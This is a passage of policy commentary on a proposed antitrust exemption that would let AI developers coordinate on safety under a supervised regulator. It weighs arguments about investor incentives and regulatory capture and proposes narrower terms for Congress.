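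Her claim about investors does not fit the evidence. By Trout's figures, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in March 2025, almost two years after Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Companies can share test results without an exemption, but an agreement to delay a dangerous model goes well beyond sharing information. Under ordinary law, a company that wants to slow down can't make sure that its rivals will too.

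Her warning about capture is much stronger, and the history of self-regulation supports it. The tobacco companies' joint research committee helped them mislead the public together. An exemption can also spread, as it did in financial regulation. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit accusing investment banks of colluding over sales of new shares, because it found that such suits would interfere with the SEC's supervision. Thomas presents his plan as a political bargain in which the industry gets uniform standards, which the companies would probably read as a promise to override the states.

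Congress could get a supervised regulator without granting all of this. It could limit the exemption to safety rules that the agency has approved in public, and exclude any agreement on prices, wages or customers. It could also let states and injured people keep suing, as they still can in many cases of securities fraud. Developers would like membership less on those terms, but Thomas's plan would require them to join.
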